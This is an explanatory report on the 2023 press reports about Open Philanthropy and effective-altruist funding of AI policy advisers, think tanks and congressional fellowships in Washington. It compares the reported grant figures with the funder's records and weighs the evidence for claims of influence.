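# Late-2023 press reports on effective-altruist funding in Washington AI policy

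## Who was paying for AI expertise in Washington in 2023?

Between October and December 2023, Politico and several other news outlets reported that donors close to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, were paying for much of the outside advice on artificial intelligence that reached the US government. The money supported think tank researchers and paid the salaries of fellows, who work temporarily in a government office or think tank at an outside body's expense. The best known of the stories, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, focused on the foundation Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small nonprofit that the foundation had helped to start. The coverage fed a claim, which still circulates, that effective altruists captured American AI policy. Judging that claim requires knowing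 who the donors were, what they paid for, and why Congress needed the help.

### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the movement to a convergence of interests in clearer thinking, more efficient charity and the long-run future of civilisation, underpinned by utilitarian moral philosophy. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare. Others prioritise preventing global catastrophes, and they came to regard advanced AI as one of the most likely causes.

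Part of their reasoning is an expected-value calculation. If a research programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then with eight billion people alive it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and far more if one also counts the people who would otherwise be born later. Few charities can offer as much for the same money. However, nobody can measure the probability. Some of the dangers may appear only in the future, as Campos and Schiff point out, so donors get little feedback on whether their strategy is working. The calculation will not persuade readers who think the true reduction is zero or unknowable.

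Concern about the dangers of AI predates the effective altruism movement. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. The institute turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might cause human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. Effective altruists took up these ideas during the 2010s.

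Two terms from this literature recur in the Washington debate: catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable disaster, and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Campos and Schiff distinguish it from the AI ethics community, which concentrates on issues such as discrimination, transparency and inequality. They add that the two groups share many concerns and that any such summary is inaccurate for some of the people it covers.

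### Moskovitz, Tuna and Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. In 2023 Politico put his fortune at nearly $19 billion. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. To find worthwhile projects, the couple partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it had directed more than $4 billion in giving since 2014. Coefficient Giving also reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes.

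Open Philanthropy's staff choose a field, look for organisations in it, investigate them and recommend grants, which another entity usually pays. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page names Good Ventures Foundation as the most common payer and also lists donor-advised funds (accounts at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts) and two affiliated bodies. This is why Open Philanthropy's announcements often describe it as "recommending" money, and why a recipient's tax records may show a different name. Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of the grants and cover the operating costs, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the organisation as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Politico therefore had good reason to trace the grants to one couple's fortune.

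### Why Congress relied on outsiders

American legislators get less help from permanent civil servants in drafting laws than legislators in parliamentary systems do, and few of them or their staff have a technical background. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published in 2026, recounts the history of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to provide technical expertise. Committee heads requested studies, the office's experts wrote them, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them. The office produced some 750 reports in 23 years. In 1995 the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed it as part of a drive for smaller government. It then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

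Nothing equivalent has replaced it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. He said Congress could pay for more, but voters often assume that it already has too many staff, and few politicians want to dispute this. Pay is another obstacle. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an appraisal written to encourage donations to Horizon, reports that fewer than 1% of people who complete a doctorate in AI go into government.

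Lobbyists, company briefings, think tanks and fellowships fill the gap in technical expertise. A fellowship gives a congressional office a technically trained person whose salary the office does not pay. Horizon was not the first such programme, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also placed technologists in Congress. Both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington was so short of technical staff. That shortage explains the demand, but whether it was healthy for one donor to meet so much of it remains an open question.

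### The organisations that received the money

**RAND** is a large nonprofit research organisation that works mostly for federal agencies. Its president in 2023, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Politico called him a luminary of the effective altruist community.

Between those two government posts, Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security. CSET opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money. Two and a half years later, it reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 publications, and that former employees were working at the National Security Council and in Congress. Its other backers gave much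 less. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, gave Georgetown $2 million in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

The **Center for a New American Security** (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. Open Philanthropy was one of many CNAS funders, and some of its grants were modest. Its *Center for a New American Security* page lists $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on the military uses of AI. Another grant, in 2020, supported the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

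**Horizon** pays technology fellows and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had helped launch CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and saw how hard it was for technical people to enter policy work. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had no legal entity to run a fellowship through, so Open Philanthropy housed the first round. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year. It also had money from the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. It is less clear how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy in late 2023, since Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked.

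### The main grants

Open Philanthropy published a page for each large grant, which makes it possible to check the newspaper's figures against the funder's own.

| Recipient and purpose | Date | Politico's figure | Open Philanthropy's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, launch of the centre (over five years) | January 2019 | $55 million | $55,000,000 |
| CSET, general support (over three years) | August 2021 | $42 million | $38,920,000 |
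| First cohort of the fellowship that became Horizon | January 2022 | nearly $3 million | $2,869,940 |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | November 2022 | $5.2 million | $5,160,000 |
| RAND, emerging technology | April 2023 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| RAND, biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million | $14,000,000 |

Four of the six figures agree, allowing for rounding. Politico's $42 million for CSET matches the size of an increase that CSET announced in August 2021. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, repeated the figure. Open Philanthropy lists $38.92 million for the same grant. It also lists a separate $8 million grant to CSET in January 2021, which Politico left out. The three CSET grants on Open Philanthropy's pages add up to $101.92 million, consistent with the think tank's statement that its funding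 had passed $100 million.

The figures for the RAND biosecurity gift are harder to reconcile. Politico reported $10 million, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million. The foundation may have enlarged the gift after the story ran. Over the whole table, the differences nearly cancel, and both columns total about $121 million.

More than three quarters of that total went to CSET, and Open Philanthropy had committed all of it by August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT made AI a pressing subject in Congress. Open Philanthropy's 2019 page *Georgetown University* argues that national security officials were too focused on technological superiority and paid too little attention to accidents and arms races, and that good advice might correct this. It also lists as a risk of the grant that CSET could do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. The foundation's views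 could have changed in the four years before the 2023 debate, but the CSET funding, the largest item in the table, is poor evidence of a campaign for the rules then under discussion.

The RAND money is closer in time to that debate. Politico described the April gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", and later in the article as a grant to study existential AI risk. The quoted phrase is Open Philanthropy's name for its category of AI grants. The foundation let Matheny decide how to spend the $5.5 million. According to its records, he assigned the money to a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security, which together cover more than extinction risk. But Matheny, RAND's president, shared the foundation's concerns, so it had little need to specify them when it gave him that much discretion.

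Open Philanthropy names all 15 fellows in the first cohort and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to Congress, where one joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and the other a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. The $2.9 million covered host organisations and running costs as well as support for the fellows, some of whom worked on biosecurity. Later cohorts put more people on Capitol Hill, so that figure is not the cost of the group Politico found there in 2023.

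The table includes the Center for AI Safety for a different reason. In May 2023 the research and advocacy nonprofit organised a public letter, signed by senior figures at the leading AI companies, which warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". The grant was made half a year earlier for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* page describes the centre's work as technical research and building up the field.

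Politico's list also omitted some grants and so understated the funding. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* page shows another $10.5 million for RAND in October 2023, the month of the story, again at Matheny's discretion. The Center for AI Safety received a further $4 million in 2023, and then about $1.9 million that October as an "exit grant", the foundation's term for a final payment when it stops supporting an organisation.

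### The autumn of 2023

These grants became news when they did because several decisions on AI were pending at the same time. In September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates before drafting legislation. He worked on the bills with Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That same month Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that would require companies to get a government licence to develop certain advanced AI systems. The White House was meanwhile preparing an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. President Biden signed it on 30 October as Executive Order 14110. Among other things, it required developers of very large models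 to report on their safety tests. Politico's first story appeared earlier in October, while the senators were still taking advice.

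## What did the late-2023 stories claim, and on what evidence?

Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying for Politico, wrote five stories about outside money and AI policy between 13 October and 30 December 2023. Laurie Clarke of Politico's European edition had published a similar story about Britain in September, and Sharon Goldman of the technology news site VentureBeat wrote two columns on the subject that winter. Most of the stories concerned donors and researchers close to effective altruism. One was about money from technology companies, and the last of Bordelon's five was largely about how effective altruists in Washington live.

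### The reports in order

Politico had covered a similar arrangement before. In the spring of 2022 Alex Thompson reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cites Thompson's report that the office's own lawyers had urged one employee to withdraw from a Schmidt-funded fellowship. Schmidt held stakes in AI companies, including a defence contractor, and had chaired a national commission on AI that called for much more federal spending on the technology to compete with China. In December 2022 Thompson reported that Schmidt had helped to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. The use of privately paid policy staff was therefore known in Washington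 before anyone wrote about Horizon, and the earlier donor wanted faster development of AI.

Clarke's story, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, came out on 14 September 2023. Its central claim was that people with ties to effective altruism had helped focus the British prime minister on AI's extreme risks shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* mentioned Politico's British and American reporting together as accounts of the same growing influence.

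Bordelon reported on 13 October that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in the offices of senators who were writing AI legislation. He linked those fellows to a network that was drawing Washington's attention to long-term risks. In the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) quotes Bordelon's warning that critics feared this would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

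On 3 December he wrote about the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had just sent six AI specialists to work in Congress. He found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the programme's money, according to a summary in Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The story's central charge was that companies were paying for advice on rules that would bind them.

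In his 16 December story, Bordelon returned to the subject of effective altruism, reporting that researchers at RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had played a key part in the executive order. Ten days later he covered a letter in which members of the House science committee questioned how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for technical standards, was handling AI research money. A grant to RAND was planned at the time. The series ended on 30 December with *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, which portrayed the effective altruists as a social group and described them as "dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach the technology".

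### What the money trail shows

Grant records are the strongest evidence in the series, and Bordelon's figures mostly match them. The records show how much a donor gave an organisation and for what stated purpose, but not what the organisation then told officials or whether the officials listened.

In December he reported "more than $15 million" in Open Philanthropy funding for RAND, about half of what the funder's pages now list for 2023. This suggests he was not trying to exaggerate the funder's reach.

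Within days, Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Her word "covertly" fits poorly, because the foundation had named its first fellows and their host offices on its own website. A better version of the complaint is that a voter or lobbyist who meets a Senate aide has no reason to look up who pays the aide's salary, so publishing the information on a foundation's website does little for them.

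Bordelon also used staff biographies to trace connections from organisations to particular offices. He found, for example, that the fellow working for Senator Blumenthal had come straight from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Blumenthal had just proposed a licensing law that would cover OpenAI's business, which is a good reason to ask what the fellow worked on. Answering that would require drafts, emails or the testimony of colleagues, and some idea of what the senator thought before the fellow arrived. Readers can easily assume from a biography that someone who worked near a decision was responsible for it.

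The AAAS story was better supported because the people concerned confirmed its main facts on the record. According to Asia Business Daily, the association gave Politico the 35% figure. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was then advising OpenAI, acknowledged proposing the programme to the association's chief executive over dinner in July. He insisted that it was a personal initiative he had never discussed with the companies he worked for, though he had told "friends", who decided for themselves whether to contribute. The association denied that donors could influence whom it hired or where it placed them. Readers can doubt these assurances, but they do not have to rely on Bordelon for the payment or Mundie's role. This was the best-confirmed case of interested parties paying for congressional staff, and those parties were technology companies.

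### Recordings, letters and critics

Bordelon also used a leaked email and a recording of a meeting. Such material can show what people inside an organisation believed they were doing, in words they had not prepared for the press. It still needs corroboration, because executives addressing their own staff have good reason to exaggerate the importance of the organisation's work.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), later summarised Bordelon's reporting in a letter to Matheny at RAND. According to that summary, Matheny had acknowledged days before Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped with it, and RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter is partisan and treats the order as a scheme to control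 speech, so it is more useful as a record of the reporting than as a judgement on it. Both descriptions of RAND's role say that it took part, but they differ over how much of the text it wrote. Only a comparison of RAND's drafts with the finished order could settle that.

The House committee's letter is easier to assess because other reporters covered it too. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes the letter, dated 14 December and led by the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, as a request for details of how NIST's new AI Safety Institute would fund and oversee its work. Politico's headline was *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The day after Politico's story, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) also focused on RAND and connected the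 letter with the think tank's role in the executive order. All three stories described real concern among legislators, but the signatories spoke for one committee, and "Congress" in two of the headlines makes them sound more numerous. The letter is good evidence that senior members of both parties wanted answers, but it doesn't show that RAND's influence was improper.

Named critics explained why they thought the arrangements mattered. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that it is a conflict of interest for staff to work in offices whose laws could benefit the companies that fund them. His argument is about incentives, so it does not depend on how any particular fellow behaved. It applies less strongly to a foundation that has no product to sell, so the funder's financial interests are a separate question.

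Other people spoke only on condition of anonymity, including several researchers who said they feared losing funding if they criticised the donors openly. They are the best witnesses to their own fear, but whether it was justified is harder to say. Outsiders cannot examine an unnamed researcher's grants, rivalries or past disputes with the people under discussion, and a fear of retaliation can be sincere even if the funder has never retaliated. Bordelon could have strengthened the point considerably with one documented case of a researcher who lost a grant after speaking out.

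### Bordelon's own view

In a newsletter interview on 18 December, two days after the RAND story, Bordelon said he thought most of the people involved were true believers who worked on extreme risks because those risks frightened them. He did not present the whole network as a front for AI companies, but he thought the donors' money had a chilling effect on dissent.

The first of these judgements is milder than many readers of the series would expect. A cynical network would push for whatever rules suited its funders, and one would look for evidence of that in the funders' accounts. With sincere believers, the worry is instead that, even without bad faith, they may hire people who share their view of the danger and find those people's arguments persuasive. They could then end up with a field in which nearly everyone agrees for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the case.

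The chilling effect could plausibly produce the same result. A think tank researcher who depends on short-term grants will hesitate to attack the largest funder in the field, even if the funder welcomes criticism. But this effect is hard to measure, because a researcher may say nothing about Open Philanthropy out of fear, agreement or lack of interest, and the published record doesn't show which. Bordelon had spoken to people who kept quiet out of fear. He could not know how many others did the same, and because his sources needed anonymity, nobody else could find out either.

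### The portrait of 30 December

The last article in the series has the most memorable phrases but the weakest evidence about policy. An unnamed biosecurity researcher in Washington called the arrival of people with effective-altruist funding "an epic infiltration". Bordelon wrote of "a small army of adherents" that had descended on the capital. The article included a comparison of the movement to a cult, remarks on race, and details of group houses and polyamory. It also included a defence of the effective altruists by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and a reply from Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

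The word "infiltration" comes from a single anonymous speaker, who offered it as a characterisation. It implies that people concealed their purpose to get in, but the documented facts are that a foundation announced grants, a fellowship programme advertised publicly, and congressional offices chose to take on fellows whose salaries they did not have to pay. One could still object to the result, but the word adds no information about methods beyond what is on the grant pages.

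The group houses are the social detail most clearly relevant to influence. People who live together share news of jobs, read each other's drafts and pick up each other's assumptions. If three advisers who appear independent to a senator's office formed their opinions together at home, the office has in effect heard one opinion three times. That would be worth reporting, but to show it, a journalist would have to establish which advisers lived together and what each had told the office, and a general description of communal living establishes neither.

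Polyamory has no evident connection with reporting requirements or licensing. A romantic relationship between, say, a grant-maker and a recipient might matter if it created an undisclosed conflict of interest, but so would a marriage. When polyamory is presented as a general trait of the group, readers mainly learn that these people are unlike other Washington policy staff.

The remarks on race relate to a more substantial dispute. Critics accuse effective altruists of neglecting the discrimination that AI systems already cause. That is a reasonable hypothesis, because people from similar backgrounds may well overlook harms that mostly fall on others. But the group's membership is at most a reason to test the hypothesis by reading what the advisers recommended.

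The cult comparison was already in circulation. VentureBeat's December column refers to "what many call a cult-like group" of wealthy and influential adherents. Taken seriously, the comparison implies that members who question the doctrine suffer for it. This is a stronger version of the chilling-effect claim, and it lacks the same evidence.

"Dominating" is the claim that most needs a comparison, because influence is relative. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year. The companies' lobbying covered many subjects besides AI, however, and a fellow inside an office may have more influence than a lobbyist outside it. Open Philanthropy's think tank grants were also much larger than its spending on fellows. Even so, judging whether one group dominated requires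 knowing what the others were doing over the same months, and Bordelon's own story about the AAAS had shown that some of them were doing something quite similar.

### Goldman's columns

Goldman took up the subject after leaving it out of her own article on the security of model weights, published on 15 December. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Her sources were two RAND researchers and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Politico's RAND story appeared on 16 December. Goldman then searched the web and the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site, and described what she found in a column for VentureBeat.

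She found many connections. Matheny sat on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and his term was due to end on 31 December. Clinton ran a book club on information security for people who considered themselves aligned with effective altruism. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, said in his profile on a site for effective altruists that he was excited about almost anything to do with the movement. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for both the RAND report on model weights and the centre that Nevo directed. Readers of her original article would have wanted to know at least about this funding, since she had presented RAND and Anthropic as separate authorities that happened to share a concern.

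Nevo replied that the connections should surprise nobody. Until recently, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. His argument has some force. Suppose that four in five experienced specialists have attended an effective-altruist event or taken a related grant. A reporter who looks up five of them will find about four connections, even if each one got the job on merit and nobody coordinated anything. The count is informative only if it is higher than the field's normal rate, which Goldman did not know. But Nevo's argument also implies that the government had few experts to consult from outside the movement, which is less reassuring about diversity of opinion.

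He also complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and said that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. He said that his centre had no direct part in the executive order, and that the order's rules on model weights followed voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before the RAND report. A shared interest in model weights was therefore poor evidence that his report had produced the rules. Nevo was defending his employer, but the sequence of the dates is easy to check.

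In January 2024 Goldman asked people outside the movement what they thought of it for her second VentureBeat column, which included a wider range of opinion than the December stories. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that large language models posed no existential threat and that his company guarded its weights for commercial reasons. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw both "thoughtful attention" to responsible use and poorly grounded fear-mongering among effective altruists. Both men ran competitors of Anthropic and stood to lose from rules based on its concerns. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thought it wrong to attribute the push for securing weights to cynical business calculation alone, but he worried that people who take the end of the world seriously will find every other risk insignificant.

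Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, had written in Barron's in December that the philosophical quarrel over effective altruism was a distraction for AI policy, and he told Goldman that the movement's ideas were not "particularly helpful". He said this under his own name while working for the think tank that Politico had described as a centre of effective-altruist influence. He also said that RAND's mix of disciplines and backgrounds would defeat anyone who tried to push an ideology there. His open dissent is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy's money had silenced RAND as a whole, though it does not disprove a chilling effect, particularly among researchers whose salaries depend on the foundation's grants.

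Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department who had helped set up its Joint AI Center, disputed the premise that officials had needed outsiders to alarm them. He said that many national security officials had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought they were being duped was wrong. Beall was then running Gladstone AI, which sells AI training and testing to government. The company had taken no philanthropic money, but he had a commercial interest in official concern about AI. His account is compatible with everything in the grant records. If officials were already worried, they had their own reasons to seek out researchers who had studied the problem, and in 2023 many of those researchers were funded by Open Philanthropy.

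## Were the congressional fellows an unusual arrangement?

Outside organisations had been paying for staff in Congress for decades before the AI fellowships began. AAAS has run fellowships for about 50 years, and IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, has sent people to congressional offices since 1974. When Open Philanthropy set up the programme that became Horizon, its organisers told applicants it would be much like the AAAS scheme. Unlike most older programmes, it recruited for only a few technologies, chiefly AI and biotechnology, and relied at first on a single foundation with strong views about both.

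### How a Horizon fellowship works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which describes the current procedure. Applicants choose between tracks in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. They answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Successful candidates train part-time online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, and finish with a weekend in Washington.

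In April and May the fellows look for a host office. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. The offices then decide whom to accept. Nearly every fellow finds a place, and most receive several offers.

Horizon pays the fellow, and the host directs and supervises the work. A standard fellowship lasts 12 months, with a possible second year, and pays $130,000 plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, get $78,000 a year, and their fellowships initially last six months. Pay was lower in 2023, when Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most fellows earned $105,000. He did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

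The first round, in 2022, was more closely tied to Open Philanthropy, which planned to pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation. Fellows bound for Congress trained full time for three weeks and then had three weeks to find an office. A second term required agreement from the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy.

Horizon has little control over a fellow's work once the fellow starts, because the senator's staff assign it. Its influence comes earlier, when it decides which candidates offices can choose from. The selection criteria therefore matter more to the dispute than the salary does.

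### What the fellows did in 2023

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows, but that figure included people at agencies and think tanks. He identified six congressional offices with a current or former Horizon fellow. Four were the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who were working on AI bills with Schumer, and Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow was the former OpenAI employee. The other two were the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

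The offices described their fellows' work differently. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and, according to a spokesperson, had limited involvement in AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research with some provisions on AI, and the committee later hired that person. The House Science Committee confirmed that its fellow worked on AI, under the direction of its policy staff. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised his AI fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Photographs from the closed AI Insight Forum in September showed Heinrich's and Rounds's fellows in the room.

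These answers support Bordelon's claim that fellows were involved in AI legislation. The evidence is good for the House Science Committee, reasonable for Heinrich and Rounds, and weak for Young. Nothing on the record shows whether Blumenthal's fellow, whose background raised the most serious question, was involved. Offices also have a motive to play down how much they depend on outsiders. Open Philanthropy had been more forthcoming, listing "drafting legislation" on its programme page among the activities of congressional fellows, along with research, preparing hearings and building coalitions.

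### Did the programme select people for their beliefs?

Bordelon also found a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. It described the fellowship as open to people who, like the foundation, were interested in "global catastrophic risks" and in how technology would affect the world over the long term. It also expressed support for "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. By October 2023 Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the passage about shared interests. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and spokespeople for both organisations also denied doing so.

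Older documents are more explicit. In its 2021 public call for the first cohort, Open Philanthropy named three main criteria besides seniority: fitness for policy work, some relevant expertise, and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.) Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* also required applicants to explain, in a statement of motivation, how their interests and plans aligned with the foundation's goals. When someone asked how selection would differ from that of TechCongress or AAAS, the organisers said they were particularly excited about fellows who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

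So the first round did select for agreement with the funder's priorities, and Horizon's denial does not fully describe how the programme began. Applicants could be interested in the risk without believing in it, for example by studying whether AI might cause human extinction and concluding that it probably won't. But an applicant who thought the whole subject was science fiction would have had trouble writing that statement of motivation.

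Open Philanthropy, however, posted these criteria on the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone could read them, and invited questions, so "hidden" is the wrong word for them. A Senate aide interviewing a fellow in 2022 probably would not have known about the post, but might have found it by searching for the programme's name.

Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesperson, also claimed that the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. Zwetsloot likewise said he had run the project independently. They may be right about who read the applications, but the foundation's name was on the criteria, and it had assigned one of its own programme officers, Luke Muehlhauser, to the fellowship. If Zwetsloot's team made every decision by applying published criteria that favoured the foundation's priorities, the foundation did not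 need to intervene in individual cases.

Evidence about later cohorts is more favourable to Horizon. The criteria in the call for 2027 include expertise in a technology but nothing about longtermism or catastrophic risk. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025), a source close to Horizon described fellows with a wide range of views, including some who were sceptical of effective altruism. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. That would be surprising if Horizon strictly tested applicants' beliefs. Fellows could still lean mildly towards concern about AI without any test, because people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI policy.

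### Companies and foundations behind the other fellows

The AAAS "rapid response" cohort is the closest comparison, since it also supplied AI specialists to the Senate in autumn 2023. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that AAAS had more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year, but seldom ran fellowships on a single issue. Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who proposed the rapid response cohort, argued that the next regular class would not arrive until September 2024, too late for the debate on AI legislation. AAAS agreed, and the programme went from idea to launch in two months.

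Five of the six fellows had doctorates, and two had worked at large technology companies. Mundie, who was still advising Microsoft's chief executive, helped find donors and contributed a small amount of his own money. The five technology companies provided 35% of the funding, and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals. None of the five funded AAAS's larger fellowship programme that year, and Google and OpenAI had never given to the association before. A general interest in scientific advice for Congress would not explain that timing, although Google, IBM and OpenAI said they were helping Congress to understand and regulate the technology.

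Horizon was among the nonprofit donors. Zwetsloot said it had given $150,000 in "leftover general funds" because Congress urgently needed people who understood AI. Horizon's tax filings also record $240,000 for TechCongress. These gifts went to programmes that ran their own selection, and they fit Zwetsloot's stated wish for more technical staff in Congress from any source, though they can also be read as extending Horizon's reach.

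Travis Moore founded TechCongress after working as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, where he could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions about a cybersecurity bill. He ended up asking a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". His programme has placed fellows since 2016, nearly 100 of them by late 2023. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, provided the initial funding, but Moore later stopped taking corporate money and turned to donors such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. He also avoids applicants who want to work on only one technology, a standard that neither Horizon nor the AAAS cohort met in its recruiting.

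The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit associated with Black members of Congress, had two technology fellows in House offices. It publicized one as "presented by" Google and the other as "presented by" Facebook. Both companies said they had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the practice was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

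| Programme in 2023 | Source of money | Subject | Congressional hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, then other donors as well | AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies | Heinrich, Rounds, Young, Blumenthal, House Science, Senate Commerce |
| AAAS rapid response | About 35% from five technology companies, the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | AI | Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly, Senate Banking |
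| TechCongress | Foundations, with no corporate money | Technology in general | House Science, Senate Commerce, Thune and others |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Google and Facebook as named sponsors | Technology | Barbara Lee, Bennie Thompson |

Heinrich and Rounds had taken AI fellows from both Horizon and AAAS, and the House Science and Senate Commerce committees had drawn on both Horizon and TechCongress. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed". Offices in that position accept help from whoever offers it, and the overlap in the table looks more like general demand for staff than a single network gaining exclusive access.

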